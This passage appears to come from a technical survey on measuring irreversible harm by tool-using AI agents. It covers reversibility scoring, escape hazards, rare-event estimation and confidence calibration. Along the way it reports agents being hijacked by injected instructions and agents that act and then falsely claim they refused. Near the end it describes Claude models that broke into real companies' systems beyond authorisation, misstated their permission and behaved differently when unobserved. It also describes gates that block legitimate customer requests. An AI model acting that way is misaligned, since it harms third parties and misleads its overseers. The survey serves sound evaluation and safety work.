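They also applied the classes to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, to see which calls would have needed human approval. Some runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether hidden instructions can hijack the agent, and the others came from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. Asking for approval before every write would have stopped 18 of these actions, and the new system would have stopped all 29. It would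 have stopped the other 11 only because it treats fetching a web page as a possible leak once the agent has read data.

In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the new system would have triggered 1,904 approval requests and the simple rule 1,895. The five classes therefore did not reduce interruptions. Only 119 of the 770 successful runs without an attack would have finished with no approval request.

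### Testing whether undoing works

Classifying an action by reversibility means predicting whether it can be undone, and Waghmare and Sufi tested some of these predictions. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the other writer's change in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which compares both edits with the saved copy, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits affected the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a human to resolve. An evaluator should therefore check both that the mistake is gone and that later work has survived.

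Whether closing a browser tab with an unsaved draft could be undone depended on the browser and the editor. Reopening the tab recovered text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three. In Git, a system for tracking versions of files, the usual way to undo a commit worked in ordinary cases but lost the record of an unfinished merge. The original list had put the Git command in R1.

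Waghmare and Sufi chose these small tests to check particular claims, so the results don't give a general recovery rate. They show why a log should record the method of recovery and the conditions it requires.

### Graded scores in POLAR

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) replaces classes with a score from 0 to 1. It is a gate that checks an agent's proposed tool calls before they run. A human first writes down how each tool's effects could be undone, using five tiers. A weight w, between 0 and 1, expresses the human's confidence in each entry.

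| Tier | Relation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another tool exactly reverses the action | w |
| T2 | The action is reversible while a stated condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| T3 | Another tool compensates, with some loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| T4 | The action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| T5 | The action has an effect outside the system | 0 |

POLAR works backwards from the last proposed call and looks for a way to undo each one. The score of the whole sequence is that of its weakest step:

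score = min(score of step 1, …, score of step n).

If the score is below 0.80, or a step has no known way back, POLAR blocks the calls.

Suppose an airline agent proposes to add a bag to a booking, move the customer to a dearer flight and email a travel certificate. The bag is in T2, and while its condition holds it scores 0.99. The flight change is in T3, because changing back could leave the customer paying a price difference. With a weight of 0.90 and a loss of 0.10, it scores 0.90 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.81. The certificate is in T5 and scores 0. (The weights are illustrative, but 0.99 and 0.81 both occur among POLAR's recorded scores.)

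The bag and the flight change together score min(0.99, 0.81) = 0.81, just enough for approval. Adding the certificate gives min(0.99, 0.81, 0) = 0, so POLAR blocks the sequence and identifies the certificate as the reason.

Taking the minimum prevents several safe steps from hiding an irreversible one, but it gives 50 flight changes the same score as one, 0.81. POLAR also calculates a cumulative loss, which adds up (1 − score) × loss over the steps. Each flight change contributes 0.19 × 0.10 = 0.019, so 50 of them come to 0.95. POLAR uses the cumulative loss only to choose between recovery plans that have already passed the threshold. A per-episode record could include both the minimum score and the cumulative loss.

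Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on τ²-bench's airline, retail and telecom tasks, attempting 150 runs for each combination of model, domain and method. Compared with no gate, POLAR raised the mean reward (roughly, the share of tasks completed) in 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain. On airline tasks, it raised the mean reward for the four weakest models, and Qwen3-8B improved from 0.35 to 0.46, but the strongest model, Qwen3.5-27B, fell from 0.66 to 0.54. On retail tasks, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21.

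POLAR blocked 1,745 calls, 910 because it found no way to undo them and 833 because of an outside effect. In retail, many of the blocked calls were returns and exchanges, which a customer may well have requested. Tasks often require irreversible actions, so a count of them measures exposure to harm but can't by itself measure misconduct.

The airline gains may have little to do with the scoring. In one test, Kang and colleagues allowed only actions with exact inverses (T1). The airline tools have no exact inverses, so POLAR blocked nearly every change to a booking. Qwen3-8B's reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of tests, so refusing almost all changes worked about as well as judging which ones were reversible. Kang and colleagues also had no labels showing whether the blocked calls were harmful, and they acknowledge that reward doesn't measure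 prevented harm.

### Relative reachability

POLAR needs a human to describe every tool. An older approach from reinforcement learning tries to derive irreversibility from the environment itself, by asking which states an agent can still reach. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define R(x; y) as how easily an agent in state x can reach state y if it acts as well as possible. If time doesn't matter, R is the probability of ever getting there. They then compare the current state s_t with a baseline state s′_t, the state the world would be in if the agent had behaved differently:

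d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) × Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

Here S is the set of all states and |S| is the number of states. For each state, the formula measures how much harder it is to reach now than from the baseline. It ignores states that have become easier to reach and averages the rest.

A room with two vases, each either intact or broken, has four possible states. The agent can reach all four from the baseline, where both vases are intact. Once it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is intact, so d = 2/4 = 0.5. If it breaks both, it loses three states and d = 3/4 = 0.75. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum of 1 in both cases, so, like POLAR's minimum, it does not distinguish a small irreversible change from a large one.

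The result depends heavily on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues compared three:

- The starting state. This blames the agent for changes that others make. In a simulated restaurant, an agent took sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it.
- The state if the agent had done nothing all episode. This can reward an agent for undoing its own good work. An agent whose task was to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt collected its reward and then put the vase back to break.
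- The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action, with a projection forward to catch delayed effects. This avoided both problems.

Even the third baseline fails when doing nothing is dangerous. If an agent is driving along a winding road, skipping an action leads to a crash. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

Office software has a similar baseline problem. If an employee closes an old account while the database agent is working, a comparison with the starting state counts the closure against the agent. Restoring the starting state would also undo the employee's work, as in the file experiment.

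Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability only in small grid worlds, and they describe the exact version as intractable for anything more complex. It compares all pairs of states and needs a simulator to work out the baseline. A database of 1,000 records, each either present or deleted, already has 2^1000 states, or about 10^301. If an agent can send emails, the state also includes what the recipients know. Later work found substitutes that need less computation. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) replaced the full set of reachability calculations with a single learned reward function, and the agent tries not to change how much of that reward it could obtain. For evaluators of tool-using agents, relative reachability is more useful as a definition than as a metric to log.

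### Hazardous actions in a lunar simulation

A simulated environment allows more direct measurement because the evaluator knows its true state. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) simulates a rover that repairs equipment and delivers cargo at a base near the Moon's south pole. The language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash plans the rover's actions.

The paper defines an action as irreversible if the rover can't return to the earlier state using its own reversible actions. Two actions met this definition: removing a module from a unit while the power is on, which damages the connector, and placing cargo at its destination, where it locks into place. A human crew could replace the connector, but the rover can't.

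An irreversible action is hazardous if the rover executes it while at least one of its preconditions is false in the simulator's true state. For example, the rover should place cargo only on an empty stand, and it needs permission from Earth to remove a module from a powered unit. The count includes each executed action once and leaves out proposals that the software holds back.

The study compares three rules for when the rover may act:

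- Huang and colleagues' own method, AKR, lets reversible actions go ahead on assumptions but requires a check of every precondition before an irreversible one.
- The K-replanner rule requires these checks before every action.
- The FF-Replan rule permits any action unless the rover knows that a precondition is false.

Of the 165 full simulation runs, 58 used AKR, 27 used the K-replanner rule, 36 used the FF-Replan rule and 44 used conventional spaceflight software. In the standard runs on nine harder missions, AKR and the K-replanner rule each completed 25 of 27, and the FF-Replan rule completed 24. These three had similar completion rates but differed more clearly in their records of irreversible actions.

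| | AKR | FF-Replan rule |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 58 | 36 |
| Irreversible actions proposed with an unchecked precondition | 23 | 21 |
| Of these, executed | 0 | 21 |
| Executed with a false precondition (hazardous) | 0 | 8 |
| Executed with all preconditions true | 0 | 13 |

Six of the eight hazardous actions put cargo onto an occupied stand, and the cargo ended up on the ground, where the rover couldn't pick it up. The other two removed a module, and Earth then refused permission for the removal. Six of the eight occurred in runs where the researchers had inserted a premature irreversible action into the plan, so the rate in ordinary operation was lower, at two in 27 runs.

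In 17 of 19 cases, AKR's check needed only one reading of a label, which took 5.7 seconds. But the rover sometimes had to put its cargo down first, and on the nine harder missions AKR's median time was 991 seconds, compared with 801 for the FF-Replan rule.

AKR's safety guarantee assumes correct sensors. About 0.7 percent of sensor readings in the full simulation were wrong. In a simplified simulation, hazardous actions first appeared at a 5 percent error rate, in 2 of 1,000 trials.

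### Lucky actions

The hazard count omits the 13 irreversible actions that the rover took without checking but that turned out well. In two of the standard runs with the FF-Replan rule, the rover removed a module before Earth replied. Neither removal was hazardous, because Earth would have agreed.

Huang and colleagues' simplified simulation shows how much luck can affect a count of hazardous actions. In 28,000 trials of the same repair, Earth refused permission half the time. A rover following the FF-Replan rule removed the module before Earth replied in 27,999 trials. The 14,169 removals that Earth would have refused count as hazardous. The other 13,830 count as safe, although the rover was just as reckless in not waiting for the reply.

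A per-episode record should count irreversible actions taken without checking a precondition, as well as those taken when a precondition was false. The unchecked count is more practical outside a simulator, where the true state may be unknown, because it requires only a list of preconditions and a log of what the agent checked. It is also less noisy, because it includes every risk the agent took, not just the ones that went wrong.

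The database agent from the first example would do poorly by this standard. It deleted 14 records after the export tool had written a file, but never opened the file to check that it contained all 14. The deletions were reversible only because the file happened to be complete. Huang and colleagues require a separate measurement and don't accept a controller's report of success as evidence.

Even a full check of preconditions can miss an action that has the wrong effect. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) defines a silent failure as an action that takes effect but does not produce the intended result, and measures what share of the actions that pass a safety check are silent failures. An evaluator can calculate this share only by comparing each action's result with a known target.

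### Calls and committed changes

The log of tool calls may not show what changed. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the request an agent sends, the change the remote system commits, and the business result the task requires. It simulates a fault in which the change goes through but the confirmation is lost. An agent that retries a payment because it seems to have failed may then charge the customer twice. The agent's log would show one failed charge and one successful charge, while the payment system would show two successful charges. With automatic retries and two small Llama models, 53 percent of trials produced a duplicate effect.

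The agent's own account can also be wrong. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that commit an irreversible action and then claim to have refused. It detects these cases by running a fixed check on the tool calls and having an LLM judge read the final response. For irreversible actions, the per-episode record should take the number of committed changes from the affected system where possible, and store the agent's calls and claims in separate fields.

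## How does the risk of irreversible harm add up?

An evaluator can observe realised harm, the damage an agent has done, but has to estimate exposure, the risk of damage the agent took. The lunar rover's lucky actions added to its exposure without doing any harm.

An evaluator can calculate the risk of a whole episode or of a year's use from the number of risky steps in the per-episode record and an estimate of the risk per step.

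### From one step to many

The hazard at a step, h_t, is the probability that the agent causes irreversible harm at step t, provided that the episode is still running and it has caused none so far. The agent gets through step t without harm with probability 1 − h_t. To get through n steps it has to get through each of them, so the probability of at least one irreversible event is

P = 1 − (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_n).

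If an agent takes 200 steps, each with an independent 0.1 percent risk of irreversible harm, the probability of at least one such harm is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18 percent. Adding the risks gives 20 percent, which is close, but the sum overstates the probability by more as the number of steps grows. For 1,000 steps, the sum is 100 percent, while the true probability is about 63 percent.

Only steps that could cause harm should be counted. An agent that reads files for 190 steps and deletes records in ten has taken ten risky steps. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) counts "safety-critical opportunities" in this way. If the probability of a violation at each opportunity, given none so far, is at least a fixed ε > 0, the probability of a violation within n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n. This bound approaches 1 as n grows, however small ε is.

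### When independence fails

The formula for P is exact if each h_t is the true hazard at that step. Evaluators rarely know these values, so they use one average rate for every step, which assumes the steps are independent and equally risky.

Suppose 10 percent of episodes involve a badly labelled database, where each step has a 1 percent risk, and the other episodes have no risk. The average risk at the first step is still 0.1 percent. But the probability of harm within 200 steps is 0.1 × (1 − 0.99^200), or 8.7 percent, about half of the 18 percent expected if every step had an independent 0.1 percent risk. It is lower because the harm is concentrated in a few episodes, some of which would have several harmful events if they continued.

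Dependence has the opposite effect when harm requires several failures at once. Suppose an agent proposes a wrong deletion in 1 percent of cases, and a second agent, which reviews the deletions, misjudges 1 percent of cases. If the two failures are independent, a wrong deletion goes through in one case in 10,000. If the same confusing records cause both failures, it goes through in one case in 100. For this reason, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) warn in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* against multiplying the reliabilities of separate components. They cite experiments in which agents that used the same model often failed together.

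### Does the hazard stay constant?

Most of the evidence on this question concerns ordinary task failure, which is much more common than irreversible harm. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that an agent has a constant hazard of failing for each minute that the task would take a human. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, and each agent would have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. It would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks about a third as long.

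Ord later concluded that hazards fall as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success against task length can't show whether they do, because differences between tasks can make the hazard appear to fall even when it is constant within each task. Suppose an agent never fails on half of its tasks and has a 10 percent hazard at every step of the others. The hazard over all tasks is 5 percent at the first step but only about 1 percent among runs that survive 20 steps, because most runs of the harder tasks have already failed. Running each task several times helps to separate the two explanations.

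Zhao also tested whether the early steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. The language model Qwen3-8B worked through 100 different chains of simple calculations, eight times each at each length. It got all 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chains ended there, but got the same 24 steps right in only 573 of 800 when the chains continued to step 48. Three further experiments, one with a different model, also found a drop. The main cause seemed to be the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. An evaluator who measures a hazard on short tasks therefore can't assume that it applies to long ones, even in their opening steps.

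### The competing-hazards model

The formula for P leaves out the other ways an episode can end. An agent that has finished its task or handed it to a human can do no more damage. In Bouke's model, a run consists of up to K attempts, and each attempt has four hazards, one for each ending:

- s_t, the probability that the agent completes the task within its permissions
- g_t, the probability of a safe stop
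- e_t, the probability of an out-of-scope effect, or "escape"
- d_t, the probability that an outside monitor halts the run.

All four are conditional on the run still being in progress at attempt t. Their sum is h_t, which in this model is the hazard of the run ending in any way. The cumulative incidence of escape, F_E(K), is the probability that the agent has escaped by attempt K:

F_E(K) = sum over t from 1 to K of e_t × (1 − h_1) × … × (1 − h_(t−1)).

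Each term is the probability that the run reaches attempt t and then ends in an escape. An escape may be reversible, but an evaluator can use the same formula for irreversible harm alone by treating that harm, instead of an escape, as the event that ends the run.

If the hazards are the same at every attempt, the sum simplifies to

F_E(K) = (e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K].

With an unlimited budget this becomes e / h, the share of escape in the total hazard. For a task that the agent cannot complete within its permissions, s is zero, so for a given e the probability of escape depends only on how readily the agent stops or a monitor halts it. With an escape hazard of 0.01 and no monitor, the agent eventually escapes in 20 percent of runs if its safe-stop hazard is 0.04, and in all runs if it never stops.

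Bouke gives an example with ten attempts in which completion and escape are equally likely and nothing else ends the run. If both hazards are 0.01, then h is 0.02 and

F_E(10) = 0.5 × (1 − 0.98^10) = 0.0915,

which appears in the paper as 0.092. If both are 0.10, then

F_E(10) = 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^10) = 0.446.

Both agents would escape half the time with an unlimited budget. Within ten attempts, one escapes in 9 percent of runs and the other in 45 percent, because the second agent's runs end much sooner, whether in completion or escape. The ratio of completion to escape therefore does not fully describe an agent's risk. Leaving out completion would overstate the second agent's risk, since an escape hazard of 0.10 per attempt with no other ending gives 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 percent, over ten attempts instead of 45 percent.

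### The largest admissible budget

In this model the budget measures exposure, much as miles driven do for cars. If the hazards stay the same, allowing more attempts can never lower the probability of escape. A company that will accept a probability of at most ε can therefore work out the largest budget it should allow:

K_max = ln(1 − ε × h / e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down.

In the example with hazards of 0.01 and a tolerance of 5 percent, K_max is 5, because the probability of escape is 4.8 percent after five attempts and 5.7 percent after six. With hazards of 0.10, K_max is 0, because a single attempt carries a 10 percent risk. If ε is at least e / h, the formula doesn't apply, because the probability of escape stays within the tolerance for any budget.

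### Why a rate doesn't carry over to another budget

An escape rate measured at one budget is not enough to determine the underlying hazards. The table shows two invented agents whose runs end only in completion or escape.

| | Quick agent | Slow agent |
|---|---|---|
| Completion hazard | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Escape hazard | 0.031 | 0.01 |
| Escapes within 10 attempts | 9.2% | 9.1% |
| Escapes within 100 attempts | 9.4% | 43% |

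An evaluation that allows ten attempts per run would show almost no difference between the two agents. But by the tenth attempt, nearly all of the quick agent's runs have ended, while about four in five of the slow agent's runs are still going. Logging the attempt at which each run ended would show this.

Knowing the hazards at one budget may still not be enough, because they can change with the budget. An agent told it has two attempts left may take more risks, or stop sooner, than one told it has 50. Bouke therefore treats K_max as valid only if the hazards don't depend on the budget. The most reliable way to measure the risk at 100 attempts is to run the agent with a budget of 100.

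Running several agents also increases exposure. If N agents work independently, the probability that at least one escapes is 1 − (1 − F_E(K))^N. For 20 copies of the slow agent with ten attempts each, this is about 85 percent. But copies of one model in one environment are unlikely to be independent, so the probability could be anywhere from 9 percent, if they all escape in the same circumstances, to 100 percent.

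### What zero observed events can show

An evaluator who has seen no irreversible event still can't conclude that the risk is zero. If the probability of an event is p per episode, n independent episodes pass without one with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n for large n.

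If no irreversible harm occurs in n episodes, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the rate of harm is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A hundred episodes without such harm leave an upper bound of about 3 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 episodes without harm, or 25,000 hours of running time at five minutes each. If one harmful event occurs, the number of episodes needed rises to about 474,000.

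Tolerating a higher failure rate or accepting a lower confidence level makes the required number of episodes much smaller. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the exact formula to simulated robots, where about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5 percent with 90 percent confidence.

Estimating how often a rare event happens takes more episodes than setting an upper limit on its rate. According to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), an event with a probability of about 1 in 100,000 may require around a million samples, which would contain about ten events.

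The 3/n bound also applies only to the conditions tested. Running 26 tasks 10,000 times each gives 260,000 episodes, but none of them will show a danger that arises only in a 27th task. And when harm is this rare, most of the episodes a judge flags would be safe, even if it wrongly flags only one in 1,000 safe episodes.

### Testing a dangerous task in stages

If a harmful outcome requires several stages, an evaluator can test each stage separately and get a much tighter upper bound on the outcome's probability from the same number of runs. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a 2024 evaluation of Google's Gemini 1.0 models by Phuong and colleagues. Each model attempted a task with four milestones, starting from a prepared state for each, and failed all ten runs at every milestone.

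If the four milestones are equally hard, 40 failures leave a 97.5 percent upper bound of 8.8 percent on the success rate at each. The probability of passing all four in a row is then at most 0.088^4, or about 6 in 100,000. But the agent may try many times, and its chances depend on what it loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts at a milestone the agent could make before its probability of completing the whole task might exceed 1 percent:

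- If each failure sends the agent back to the start, the same record covers 185 attempts. (A simpler method of proof covers 169.)
- If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the record covers only ten.

Agents that save files as they work are probably closer to the second case.

The calculation requires that the agent has no other route to the goal, and that it is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than in the test. The second condition would fail if a hidden shared cause, such as a leaked password, made every milestone easy. The agent could then be nearly as likely to pass all four milestones as to pass one.

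### Searching the tree of trajectories

When an agent chooses its words with some randomness, the same task can produce many trajectories, and a few test runs will show only the likely ones. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* that evaluators should search the possible trajectories instead of sampling a few. Their system, BOA, builds a tree in which each branch is a short piece of text that the model could write next. When the text contains a valid tool call, BOA runs the call and continues from the result. It explores widely at first and then follows the branches that look most dangerous. An LLM judge labels the outcomes.

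BOA ignores trajectories that are much less likely than a typical one of the same length. The user sets this threshold, which the paper calls a likelihood budget. The safety score is

S = (total probability of safe trajectories above the threshold) / (total probability of all trajectories above the threshold).

Lin, Suri and colleagues tested four open-weight models on 72 prompts and compared BOA with a single run in which the model always picks the most likely next word. BOA found unsafe trajectories for some prompts that looked safe in the single run. Even on prompts where all four models had looked safe, Llama 3.1 70B averaged 0.88. Over all prompts, Llama scored 0.52 and Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.53. BOA took two to six minutes per prompt on average.

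These scores may not be true probabilities. In the description of the experiments, the score is the fraction of explored trajectories that the judge labels safe. If that fraction is not weighted by probability, it will make models look more dangerous than they are, because BOA is designed to explore dangerous branches. BOA also assumes that the judge is right and that the environment always responds the same way to the same action. Even a score of 1 would not rule out harm, because the search leaves out the least likely trajectories.

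### Sampling from a more dangerous model

Importance sampling estimates how often a rare event occurs by making it more common and then correcting for the change. The evaluator alters the model so that it produces harmful outputs more often, then samples from the altered model. Each harmful output x gets a weight of p(x) / q(x), where p(x) is its probability under the original model and q(x) is its probability under the altered one. Harmless outputs get a weight of zero, and the average weight across all samples estimates the original rate of harm. If 50 of 500 samples from the altered model are harmful, and each harmful output is 1,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

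*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a model's internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. This method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

They also put 313 harmful requests to five models and showed that a single run can miss much of the risk. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1 percent to 27 percent.

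In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) retrained the model's weights to make the event more common, and estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For the rarest events in their simplest tests, which looked for particular tokens, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. The estimates were still rough. For a typical event rarer than 1 in 10 million on GPT-2, 95 percent of the estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

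The main danger of importance sampling is that the altered model may produce one kind of harm often and another hardly ever. Most estimates will then be too low, and a few will be far too high. The problem grows with the length of the trajectory, because its weight multiplies one ratio per token, so small differences compound. Yang and colleagues used only two small models, and both studies measured generated text, not the actions of agents with tools. Importance sampling also requires the probability of each token, and altering a model requires access to its internals, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack.

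Other methods leave the model as it is. Weighted ensemble sampling spends more of its samples on partly written outputs that seem likely to lead to the event, and adjusts their weights to compensate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a related method, multilevel splitting, which reaches the event through a series of easier intermediate targets. This produced fewer estimates of zero. The paper also scores estimates with a rule that can penalise underestimates more than overestimates, which makes sense if missing a danger is the worse mistake.

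In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) address a different problem, which is how risk grows with the number of distinct requests. They measure how likely each test request is to cause a given behaviour, fit a statistical distribution to the highest of these probabilities, and extrapolate to the much larger number of requests in real use. This works only if future requests resemble the test requests.

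Of these methods, BOA applies most directly to agents with tools, and it also gives developers examples of dangerous trajectories to fix. Importance sampling is better for estimating a rate, but nobody has yet shown that it works on long agent episodes.

### Probability times severity

With severity in money, the product behind the Princeton study's safety score becomes an expected loss:

expected loss = probability of harm × average loss when harm occurs.

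Pan and colleagues use this product as a simple measure of an agent's risk. *Defining a Metric-Driven Approach for Learning Hazardous Situations* (Fiorino, Naeem and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of it for reinforcement learning. Its Hazard Indicator adds up the probabilities of reaching each failure state within a set number of steps, and its Risk Indicator first multiplies each probability by the cost of that failure. If a robot has a 10 percent chance of a failure that costs $10 and a 1 percent chance of one that costs $1,000, the Risk Indicator is 1 + 10 = 11, with the rarer failure contributing ten times as much. The researchers looked only three steps ahead in their experiments and found that looking much further could make the indicators less useful.

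Expected loss is a sensible basis for decisions about small, frequent losses, because they average out. It is less useful for rare losses that would bankrupt the operator, who may not survive long enough for them to average out. Suppose one agent has a 10 percent chance of losing $1,000 in each episode, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $10 million. Both have an expected loss of $100 per episode. If a company with $5 million runs 10,000 episodes with the first agent, it will lose about $1 million, give or take some tens of thousands. With the second, it will probably lose nothing, but it has a 9.5 percent chance of going bankrupt.

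Rare large losses are also hard to detect. The second agent has a 99 percent chance of causing no loss in 1,000 test episodes, so its estimated expected loss would most likely be zero. Pan and colleagues describe this pattern, in which most failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, as common among AI agents.

Some losses have no clear upper limit. If the probability of a loss greater than x dollars falls only in proportion to 1/x, the expected loss is infinite, and the average of any sample will depend mostly on its largest value. Other losses, such as a death or the exposure of medical records, have no agreed monetary value, so counting them again requires choosing severity weights.

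### The case for a separate ceiling

A company can use expected loss for ordinary losses and set a separate ceiling on the total irreversible loss it is willing to risk. Then an agent can't make up for exceeding the ceiling by completing more tasks.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) applies such a limit within an episode. Before each step, the software estimates how bad the worst outcomes could be and compares this estimate with the remaining budget for safety costs. If the step would exceed the budget, the software rejects it and prompts the agent for another. It compares usefulness only among steps that fit within the budget.

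Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, sets one ceiling on the total unrecoverable loss from a whole group of agents. In a simulation, a company's 50 purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and the ceiling was $250,000. The company could recover an average of 75 percent of an order's value. A price alert then prompted all the agents to buy at once. When the software checked only each agent's own limits, it approved every order, and the total loss exceeded the ceiling in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the ceiling. With 1,000 agents, the loss was 48 times the ceiling.

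With the shared budget, the software charges each order 52 percent of its value, a loss that only one order in 20 should exceed, and refuses any order that would take the total above $250,000. The loss stayed below the ceiling in all 300 runs. Mohammadi gives an upper bound of 1.3 percent on the probability of exceeding it. (The rule of three gives 1 percent; the difference comes from the choice of interval.)

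Mohammadi also tested a circuit breaker, which stops all agents once the observed loss reaches the ceiling. Losses slightly exceeded the ceiling when the breaker received loss data immediately, and reached 2.2 times the ceiling when the data arrived 50 time steps late. Agents may take more irreversible actions before a control based on realised harm responds, so a ceiling has to limit exposure.

The shared budget may have blocked some orders worth placing. It allowed all routine orders before the price alert, but only 14 percent of the orders in the rush that followed. It also depends on correct estimates of loss. If one event, such as the bankruptcy of a common supplier, made every order a total loss, the company could lose $250,000 / 0.52, or about $481,000, without a recorded breach of the budget.

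## How is uncertainty recorded, and does the agent stop when it should?

The per-episode record should include the agent's uncertainty, such as whether it has matched the right customer records. It should not include the evaluator's uncertainty about the agent's true completion rate, which concerns the whole set of episodes. An evaluator who has watched the agent complete 8 of 10 episodes can narrow that uncertainty by running more, but this does not reduce the agent's doubts about a particular customer.

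A company can use the agent's uncertainty to decide which results a person should check. An evaluator can measure how confident the agent is and whether it stops when it can't finish the task properly.

### Ways to measure confidence

| Method | What it costs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before the run | One question | The agent has not yet seen the data or any tool faults |
| Ask during the run | One question at each chosen step | The question may change what the agent does next |
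| Ask after the run | One question | The answer comes too late to prevent harm |
| Read token probabilities | Little, but the model's provider must disclose them | They reflect doubt about wording as well as about the task |
| Compare repeated samples | Several runs, each in a fresh environment | The agent may make the same mistake every time |

Rabanser and colleagues ask the agent for its confidence after the run, so the question cannot affect what it did. Their prompt tells the agent to consider, among other things, whether it encountered any errors. If the reply contains no usable number, their software estimates one from the number of errors in the run. A log should mark these estimates, because they did not come from the agent.

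Rabanser and colleagues chose self-assessment because companies that sell access to leading models don't usually reveal token probabilities or the model's internal state. Training a separate program to predict failure requires labelled runs, and using a second model as a judge adds cost and delay. But anyone who can run an agent five times, as they did, can also measure how much the runs disagree, so they go too far in calling self-assessment the only method available to ordinary users of these models.

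One consistency score compares the outcomes of repeated runs of the same task. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs, the score for that task is (2p − 1)². With five runs, the score is 1 when all end the same way and 0.04 when three succeed and two fail. An agent that fails all five runs also scores 1, so a high score doesn't prove that the agent is right. In live use, an evaluator can't repeat a deletion five times, but can sample the agent's next action five times without executing any of the samples.

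Token probabilities are harder to interpret because they can be split between phrasings of the same action, such as "delete the older record" and "remove the older record", even when there is no uncertainty about which record to delete.

Confidence can also change a lot during a run. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) points out that uncertainty and ambiguity compound over an agent's turns, so a confidence estimate given before the first step may soon be out of date. Later estimates aren't necessarily better, as the overconfident budget predictions in BAGEN showed. Instead of asking the model for its confidence, *Knowing When to Quit* adds a small component that reads the model's internal state at each reasoning step and estimates the chance of a correct answer. The model quits when the estimate falls below a threshold. On the hardest mathematics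 problems, this nearly doubled accuracy among the answers the model did give. The method requires access to the model's internals, and these tests involved reasoning without tools.

### How the question affects the answer

Stated confidence depends on what the evaluator asks. Anthropic found this in 2026 when it investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The exercises should have had no internet access, but a misconfiguration allowed it. Researchers inserted questions at various points in the transcripts.

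When researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether it had authorisation to access its target, it answered yes in 75 percent of samples, and in one of them it put the probability at 95 percent. They then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, and the model acknowledged every time that it had no permission. Claude Mythos 5 more readily acknowledged possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

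Asking the agent a question can also change what it does next. When the researchers added a notice to the target's output that access was not permitted, Opus 4.7 acted against the target in about 23 percent of samples, down from about 69 percent. A question about permission might work as a similar reminder. To measure confidence without this effect, an evaluator can copy the conversation, ask the question in the copy and let the original run continue. But if the company plans to ask the same question in real use, the evaluator should ask it in the run itself, because the reminder will then be part of how the agent works.

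### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Calibration is measured over a set of episodes, by checking whether, for example, the agent succeeds in about 80 percent of the episodes where it states 80 percent confidence. A single episode provides only one stated confidence and one outcome. An agent that reports 95 percent confidence and then fails may still be well calibrated, because a well-calibrated agent fails in about one in 20 episodes at that confidence.

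Suppose the database agent attempts five tasks.

| Episode | Confidence | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | success (1) | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.95 | failure (0) | 0.9025 |
| 3 | 0.85 | success (1) | 0.0225 |
| 4 | 0.75 | success (1) | 0.0625 |
| 5 | 0.55 | failure (0) | 0.3025 |

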